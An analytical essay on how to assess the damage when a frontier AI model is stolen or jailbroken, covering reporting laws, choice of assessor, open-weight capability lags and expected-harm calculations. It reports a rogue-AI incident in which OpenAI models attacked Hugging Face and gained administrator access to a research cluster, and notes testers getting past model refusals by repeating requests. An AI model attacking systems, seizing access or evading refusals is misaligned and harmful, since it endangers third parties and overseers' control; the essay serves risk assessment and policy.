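An earlier version of New York's law was better suited to damage assessment. The bill on the New York State Senate website defined a safety incident as one that provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so developers would have had to consider hazard before anyone was hurt. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced that article. This made the law less suited to cases of stolen weights, because a warning is most useful before the thief has used them.

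The EU code, published in July 2025, comes closest to what a damage assessor needs. Developers who sign it agree to report the theft of weights within five days of learning of it, even if it has caused no injury. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover the harm, the chain of events and the causes. Developers must also update their risk report on the model if they have reason to think their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. Theft could easily undermine that case, since a thief can run a copy of the model without the developer's filters.

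The US order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order does not require developers to report anything. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough, using classified tests of hacking ability. In August a White House official said the administration had finalized the arrangement but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

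Those tests could still help after a leak, because the government would already know how the leaked model compared with others at hacking. The order also creates a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, which could help likely targets repair their systems before an attack. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported in June that Representative Josh Gottheimer was preparing a bill to require testing of frontier models. But tests before release can only forecast the damage from an exposure.

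Lawmakers could require much more without waiting for better science. US intelligence agencies have seven days to send Congress an initial appraisal of the damage from a significant leak. An AI developer could do the same after a theft of model weights. It could give a rough baseline and a range for the added hazard, then update both as evidence arrives.

### Choosing the assessor

The developer has the best access to evidence. It holds the logs, has the exact version of the model that was exposed, and employs people who know how that model behaves. These advantages matter most in the first few days. But the developer is the least independent assessor, and it may know little about what criminals or foreign intelligence services could already do.

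ODNI lets an intelligence agency assess a loss alone only if the loss affects no other agency. By the same logic, an AI developer should rarely assess a serious exposure alone, because most of the people at risk are outside the company.

A government body can use intelligence about who obtained a model and what they want. It can also assess similar thefts from several developers together, which no single company can do. But governments often have less technical expertise, and they may not know a company well enough to ask for the right records.

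One way to prepare is to put government staff inside the companies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed resident inspectors, like those in nuclear safety, with special access to security information. It also recommended regular interviews with employees and a government unit for AI emergencies. An inspector who already knew where a developer kept its logs could save a lot of time after an exposure.

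Governments have their own interests, though. It would be awkward for the US Commerce Department, which issued the export order against Fable 5, to conclude that the jailbreak had been trivial. A damage assessment should therefore not be left to the officials who ordered the response or to prosecutors seeking a conviction.

Outside auditors can be independent of both the company and the government, but only if they control what they examine. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave the research organizations METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to 13.

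According to OpenAI's timeline, the misbehavior ran from at least May 12 to July 19, so those seven days were only about a tenth of it. They also ended before the models gained administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster. The week covered most of the attack on Hugging Face, so it may have suited METR and Redwood's purpose, which was to study the models' behavior. But an investigation limited to one week could not check OpenAI's full account of what its models had affected.

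Victims are another source of evidence outside the developer's control. Hugging Face published its own report in July, with lines of code and evidence from its systems. Forlini found OpenAI's later report notably less technical and pointed out that it left out the instructions OpenAI had given the models.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to be skeptical of companies "checking their own homework". They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend a waiting period for people moving between auditing and industry. The company could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions. Several of these researchers work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from more auditing,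 but the protections are sensible whoever carries out the work.

Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance, which depend on how much an auditor has to take on trust. Current practice reaches the first level at best. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company, but they say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Even a good audit in 2026 therefore relies partly on records that the company chose and could have altered.

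Who should lead the assessment depends on the type of exposure. A developer can make the first assessment of a jailbreak, as long as outsiders can repeat its tests and choose harder ones. A government body should lead after a theft of model weights, because the most important evidence may be intelligence about the thief. In both cases, outside auditors should decide which dates and records to examine, and publish any disagreement with the lead assessor. The people who approved the model's release or ran its security should answer the assessors' questions but not write the findings.

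## Assessing an AI exposure step by step, with a worked example

No standard procedure exists for assessing the damage from an AI exposure. The seven steps below combine methods from the intelligence and AI cases with checks that might have caught some of the errors in those cases. Nobody has tried the whole sequence on a real exposure.

1. Establish which model got out, and to whom.
2. Test that version as the recipients could use it, without its safeguards if they could remove them.
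3. Give the same tasks to the best alternatives the recipients already had.
4. Estimate who can run the model, and what they want to do with it.
5. Estimate when an equally capable model will become public.
6. Search for evidence that someone used the exposed model.
7. Report a range for the added hazard, with dates for revising it.

### Testing what the recipients gained

The assessor needs to know the exact version of the model, which tools came with it, who certainly had access and who might have had access. Listing what the recipients would still need to make the model dangerous also helps, because they may be able to get it elsewhere. People who thought the capture of the *Pueblo*'s cipher machines was harmless had assumed that nobody was stealing the keys.

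Someone who copies the weights can remove the safeguards, so the assessor should test the model without them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. If the recipients only had access to a hosted model, its filters were still working, so the assessor should leave them on and try the jailbreaks the recipients could plausibly have known.

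The same applies to the alternatives. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models, so the assessor should include any model whose safeguards the recipients could afford to break.

As in Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with other models, the tasks should stay the same while the model changes. The assessor should also record the cost and number of attempts. At the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Suppose a leaked model succeeds in half its runs and a cheap public model in a tenth. Seven runs of the public model would have a

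1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52 percent

chance of at least one success, if the runs are independent. The public model would then be almost as useful wherever failure costs nothing. It would be much less useful against a company whose security staff would notice the first failed attempt.

### Who can run the model

The largest models need expensive hardware. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, describes its Kimi K3.1 Pro as being in the 3-trillion-weight class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Even at half a byte per weight, a model that size would need 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, far more than a home computer has. But a criminal gang could rent the hardware. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) put the cost of one piece of expert-level security work by an open-weight model at roughly $1,000.

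Hardware also becomes less of a barrier over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card match the performance of the leading models within a year. The baseline will therefore rise even for people who can't afford to rent hardware. The finding is about later, smaller models, so it doesn't mean that anyone can run the stolen model at home.

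The assessor must then consider what different people could do with the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring uplift separately for each kind of user. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but they still lack practical skill. Organized groups can pool their skills and equipment. A state may gain less in relative terms because it is already capable, but a modest improvement in a well-equipped state laboratory could matter more than a large one in a home laboratory.

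As with the leaked NSA tools, the assessor should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of user and add the results. The same paper warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratory trials, so the assessor should take the figures for criminals and states from the same kind of study.

### When public models catch up

A stolen model loses most of its advantage when anyone can download an equally capable one. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests, between OpenAI's closed models GPT-5.4 from March (157) and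 GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), each made their own estimate in July. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated the lag in general ability in December.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
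| UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Raschka's figure would mislead someone assessing a stolen hacking model. Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so the model's general scores are a poor guide to how well it hacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that other Chinese developers were training their open-weight models to be better at hacking. The lag therefore depends partly on what a few companies decide to release.

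The estimates also count time differently. UK AISI counted from the release of a closed model to the release of an open one that matched it. Epoch AI counted back from October to when the leading closed models last scored about the same as GLM-5.3. But Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 by mid-August, only about five months after GPT-5.4 came out. Axios reported that Z.ai was then giving access only to selected security partners. For a damage assessment, the baseline catches up when outsiders can download the weights, even if the developer announced the model earlier.

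A lag based on average scores can also hide a large gap in the most dangerous ability. The best example is an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, which the British and American testing bodies examined together in July 2026, before Moonshot released its weights. One of their tests, ExploitBench, covers 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets from making the software crash to running its own code on the target's computer, which is the most serious result. The other test is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

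| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, flaws used to run the attacker's code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
| Simulated attack, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking a month earlier. But in 41 attempts it never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so about half the time. If a thief wanted that ability, Kimi K3 had done little to raise the baseline. However, a model with a true success rate of 7 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of failing all 41 attempts.

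Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten tries, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is weaker evidence about companies with good security. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and Kimi K3 has been part of the baseline since then.

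Past lags are a poor guide after a sudden jump in ability. UK AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's index, and six months after its April announcement the best open-weight model was still 5 points below it. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was premature in arguing in June that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute about restricting Mythos Preview irrelevant. For someone who got into Mythos Preview in April, a lag of six and a half months would therefore have been close to the minimum.

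The lag can also be much shorter, because the baseline includes closed models that an attacker can access. GPT-5.5, released in the same month as Mythos Preview, was the second model to complete the simulated network attack, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute noted that such tests don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from a model. But for an attacker who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, the head start from a stolen copy of Mythos Preview might have been about a month.

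The assessor also has to count from the model's release date. If open-weight models usually take six and a half months to catch up with a released model, a thief who steals one four months after its release has only two and a half months before they match it. A thief who steals an unreleased model may have much longer.

### Calculating the added hazard

The added hazard is the harm to be expected with the exposure minus the harm to be expected without it, summed until the baseline catches up:

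added hazard = Σ (Hₜ with exposure − Hₜ without exposure), for t = 1 to T

Here Hₜ is the expected harm in month t, and T is the month in which an equally capable model becomes public. The harm in each month is a product of four numbers:

H = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

Researchers have used similar formulas to forecast the risk from a model before its release. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the same four factors to estimate the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the risk without an AI assistant from the risk with one. A damage assessment instead compares against the best alternative available to the same people, which may itself be an AI model.

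In an invented case, 40 criminal groups obtain a stolen model. Each group tries twice a month to break into a company. Attempts succeed 5 percent of the time with the stolen model and 2 percent with the best alternative. An equally capable model becomes public after 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch AI's range.

attempts = 40 × 2 × 6.5 = 520

successes with the stolen model = 520 × 0.05 = 26

successes without it = 520 × 0.02 = 10.4

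added successes = 26 − 10.4 = 15.6

The groups use the stolen model in all 26 break-ins, but they would have managed about 10 without it. If a break-in does $2 million of damage on average, the added hazard is about $31 million. Counting every break-in that involved the model would give $52 million.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Successes with the model | Successes without it | Added |
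|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 10.4 | 15.6 |
| An equal model becomes public after one month | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Each group makes one attempt a month | 13 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Each group makes four attempts a month, with or without the stolen model | 52 | 20.8 | 31.2 |
| The stolen model lets each group make four attempts a month instead of two | 52 | 10.4 | 41.6 |
| Public models improve steadily, from 2 to 5 percent over the 6.5 months | 26 | 18.2 | 7.8 |

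The two rows with four attempts a month show why an assessor should ask whether the exposure changes how often people attack. If the groups would have made four attempts anyway, the stolen model only makes each one more likely to succeed. If the model does the tedious work and lets them double their attempts, the exposure also accounts for the extra attempts. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts, which keeps the calculation simple but leaves this effect out.

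The last row corrects a simplification in the formula, which treats the baseline as flat until the day public models catch up. Public models usually improve in several steps before then, and each step reduces the stolen model's advantage. The formula therefore overstates the added hazard, here by a factor of two.

The assessor can also undercount, because some of the harm from the exposure may come after the baseline has caught up. For example, a gang might use the stolen model to get into a company's network in the fifth month and wait until the tenth to demand a ransom. The assessor should count that attack, because the exposure gave the gang the advantage that made it possible.

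The number of attempts is also one of the hardest inputs to estimate. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on one kind of attack. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Testing the model can help estimate the chance of success, but it provides almost no information about how many gangs will use the model. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now, and the same caution applies to the numbers in this example. The calculation still shows which assumption matters most. Here it is the lag, so the assessor should spend more time estimating when an equally capable model will be public than determining whether there are 40 groups or 45.

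### What it means if nobody finds any use

The search for evidence of use should begin with whatever records exist, such as the developer's logs for a hosted model or a cloud company's records of who rented hardware. If the comparison tests show that the stolen model finds software flaws that public models miss, an attack through one of those flaws is a reason to suspect that the attacker used the stolen model.

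Investigators can sometimes tell that an attack used AI. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. It is harder to show that an agent ran on a particular stolen model.

A general rise in attacks is weaker evidence. In October 2026, companies announced a wave of critical software flaws, which some people called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses whether this was when the dangers of AI hacking became real. Lambert points out that cryptocurrency companies have a very long history of break-ins, so a new one is poor evidence that AI is causing new harm. Blaming such a rise on one exposed model would be even harder.

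Suppose investigators have a 20 percent chance of tracing each break-in in the example, and they have traced none. If the break-ins are independent, the number traced follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of tracing none is e^(−m), where m is the expected number traced.

With a lag of 6.5 months: m = 0.2 × 26 = 5.2, and e^(−5.2) ≈ 0.6 percent

With a lag of one month: m = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and e^(−0.8) ≈ 45 percent

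If there had been about 26 break-ins, hearing of none would be very surprising, so the assessor should look for the mistake in that estimate. Perhaps fewer groups had the model, or it helped them less than the tests suggested. If only about four break-ins were likely, the chance of hearing of none would be close to 50%.

The assessor can also work out how many break-ins are still plausible. The 95 percent upper limit is the expected number S at which silence would have only a 5 percent chance:

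e^(−0.2 × S) = 0.05, so S ≈ 3.0 / 0.2 = 15

In the example, the exposure adds 15.6 of every 26 break-ins, or three in five, so it would add about 9 of the 15. Finding no traced incidents is therefore consistent with as many as 9 extra break-ins, or $18 million of damage.

All this depends on the assumption that investigators would trace 20 percent of the break-ins. If they would trace only 5 percent, the upper limit rises to 60, more than twice the original estimate, so finding none rules out very little. *Beyond the Binary* warns against mistaking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models for evidence of safety. That is good advice when investigators can trace almost none of the misuse, but it is too strong as a general rule. If they would trace one break-in in five, finding none is good evidence against a large number of break-ins.

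The Poisson calculation also assumes that investigators have an independent chance of tracing each break-in. They may instead depend on a single source of evidence, such as one informant or one distinctive feature of the model's code. If there is a 20 percent chance that this evidence exists and will expose every break-in, there is an 80 percent chance that investigators will trace none, even after a hundred break-ins. An assessor who is unsure which situation applies should not put much weight on the upper limit.

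Tracing also takes time. Chinese hackers first used an NSA tool three years before Symantec published evidence of it. Six weeks without a report of misuse means much less than two years without one, so the 20 percent should be the share that investigators would have traced by the date of the assessment.

### Giving a range and revising it

A single figure such as 15.6 looks far more certain than it is. The lowest reasonable estimate might be 1.2 added break-ins, which assumes a one-month lag and one attempt a month. The highest might be the 41.6 in the table.

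Even a range this wide can be enough to make a decision. Suppose that warning the likely targets costs $1 million and would prevent half of the added break-ins. Even at the low end of the range, the warning would prevent 0.6 break-ins and save $1.2 million, so it is worth sending. The assessor would need better evidence for a measure that costs $20 million, because whether it is worth taking depends on where the true figure falls in the range.

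Where there is too little evidence for numbers, the assessor can still judge each part of the calculation separately. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) does this for the effect of smaller wars on catastrophic terrorism. It considers the number of attempts, the success rate and the severity one at a time, and gives a level of confidence for each path to harm. It judges, with moderate confidence overall, that the spread of AI capabilities is "highly likely" to raise the success rate but unlikely to raise the number of attempts. These phrases come from a British government scale that ties each one to a range of probabilities. With such a scale, readers in 1999 would have known what "probably accelerated" meant in the assessment of China's warheads, though they would still have needed an estimate of the time gained.

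The assessor should set revision dates in advance, because an organization that would like to forget an exposure has little reason to revisit the assessment. The US deadlines for intelligence leaks are a reasonable model for the first few months, but the 90 days between briefings may be too long for AI. The best open-weight model for hacking changed twice between June and October 2026, from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 and then to GLM-5.3. A much stronger new public model should therefore prompt a revision regardless of the schedule, as should an incident traced to the exposure or the discovery of a related leak.

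### When each exposure looks harmless beside the last

Comparing every exposure with the current baseline can make each increase look minor while the total hazard climbs. This is the main objection to such comparisons, and it also applies to the marginal-risk approach to open models.

Some developers include this kind of comparison in their safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a threshold that a model crosses if it gives a novice material help with a weapon "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Under this wording, every dangerous model that becomes public makes it harder for the next one to cross the threshold. The framework also doesn't define how much help is "material".

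The objection is right about total hazard, but it doesn't show that the comparison is wrong. If the exposed model gave people nothing new, withdrawing it would not make anyone safer, and an assessor who reported a large increase would be attributing to it hazard that other models had created. The assessor can answer the objection by also reporting the change in total hazard since a fixed earlier date.

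Suppose the 40 groups succeeded in 2 percent of their attempts in January, and that three exposures during the year each raised this by one percentage point. With 80 attempts a month, the results would be:

| | Chance of success | Added by this exposure, per month | Added since January, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2% | – | – |
| After the first exposure | 3% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| After the second | 4% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
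| After the third | 5% | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The middle column helps a developer decide what to do about its own model. The right-hand column is more useful to a hospital deciding how much to spend on security, because the hospital has to protect its computers from the total danger, whoever caused it.

Murray and colleagues used a fixed baseline of this kind, comparing attackers who use AI with attackers who use little or none. In seven of their nine scenarios, the models available at the time increased the estimated risk. An assessor can choose a more recent baseline date and measure the change directly. Because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, anyone can run an old one years later and compare it with the newest model on the same tasks.

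The comparison should also account for better defenses. If companies fix their software faster than the models improve, the total hazard could fall even though every new model is better at hacking than the last. Measuring the old model's success rate on today's software would capture some of that effect.

### Rare catastrophes

Averages work reasonably well for frequent crimes of moderate size, but they mislead when most of the expected harm comes from one very unlikely event. Suppose that in the original example, 1 percent of break-ins cause $5 billion of damage each, perhaps by shutting down a power grid, while the rest cause $2 million each. The 15.6 added break-ins would then do about $810 million of damage on average. But there is about an 86 percent chance that none of them would be disastrous and the damage would be only about $31 million. Otherwise, it would be at least $5 billion.

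The problem is much worse for biological weapons. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated how much future AI models might increase the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. He considered models that would enable an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and help attackers plan the operation. He assumed that nobody had taken further precautions.

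| Righetti's estimate | Without such models | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90 percent range for expected deaths | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the estimates and gave their own. Their typical estimate of the yearly chance with such models was somewhat lower, at 0.6 percent, and they were also very uncertain.

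The figure of 14,000 deaths a year is an average. On Righetti's figures, there would be no such epidemic in about 99 years out of 100, but one that did occur could kill about 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. A damage assessment should therefore report the chance of the event and its likely size separately, along with the average, because the average alone could suggest a steady yearly toll.

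Suppose that someone stole a model of this kind and that public models caught up after 6.5 months. Using Righetti's figures, the theft would add about

(1.0 − 0.15) × 6.5 / 12 ≈ 0.46 percentage points

to the chance of an epidemic, or roughly 1 in 220. It would also add about 6,500 expected deaths. This assumes that everyone who would use the public model could also use the stolen one. If only a few people had copies, the increase would be much smaller.

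The absence of an epidemic during those months would barely change the estimate, because the chance of no epidemic would be about 99.5 percent with the stolen model and 99.9 percent without it. Even if the yearly risk stayed constant, it would take about 300 years without an epidemic to rule out a 1 percent yearly chance at the 95 percent level. The assessor therefore has to rely on tests of what people can do with the model, and on intelligence about who has it and whether they are trying to obtain the materials.
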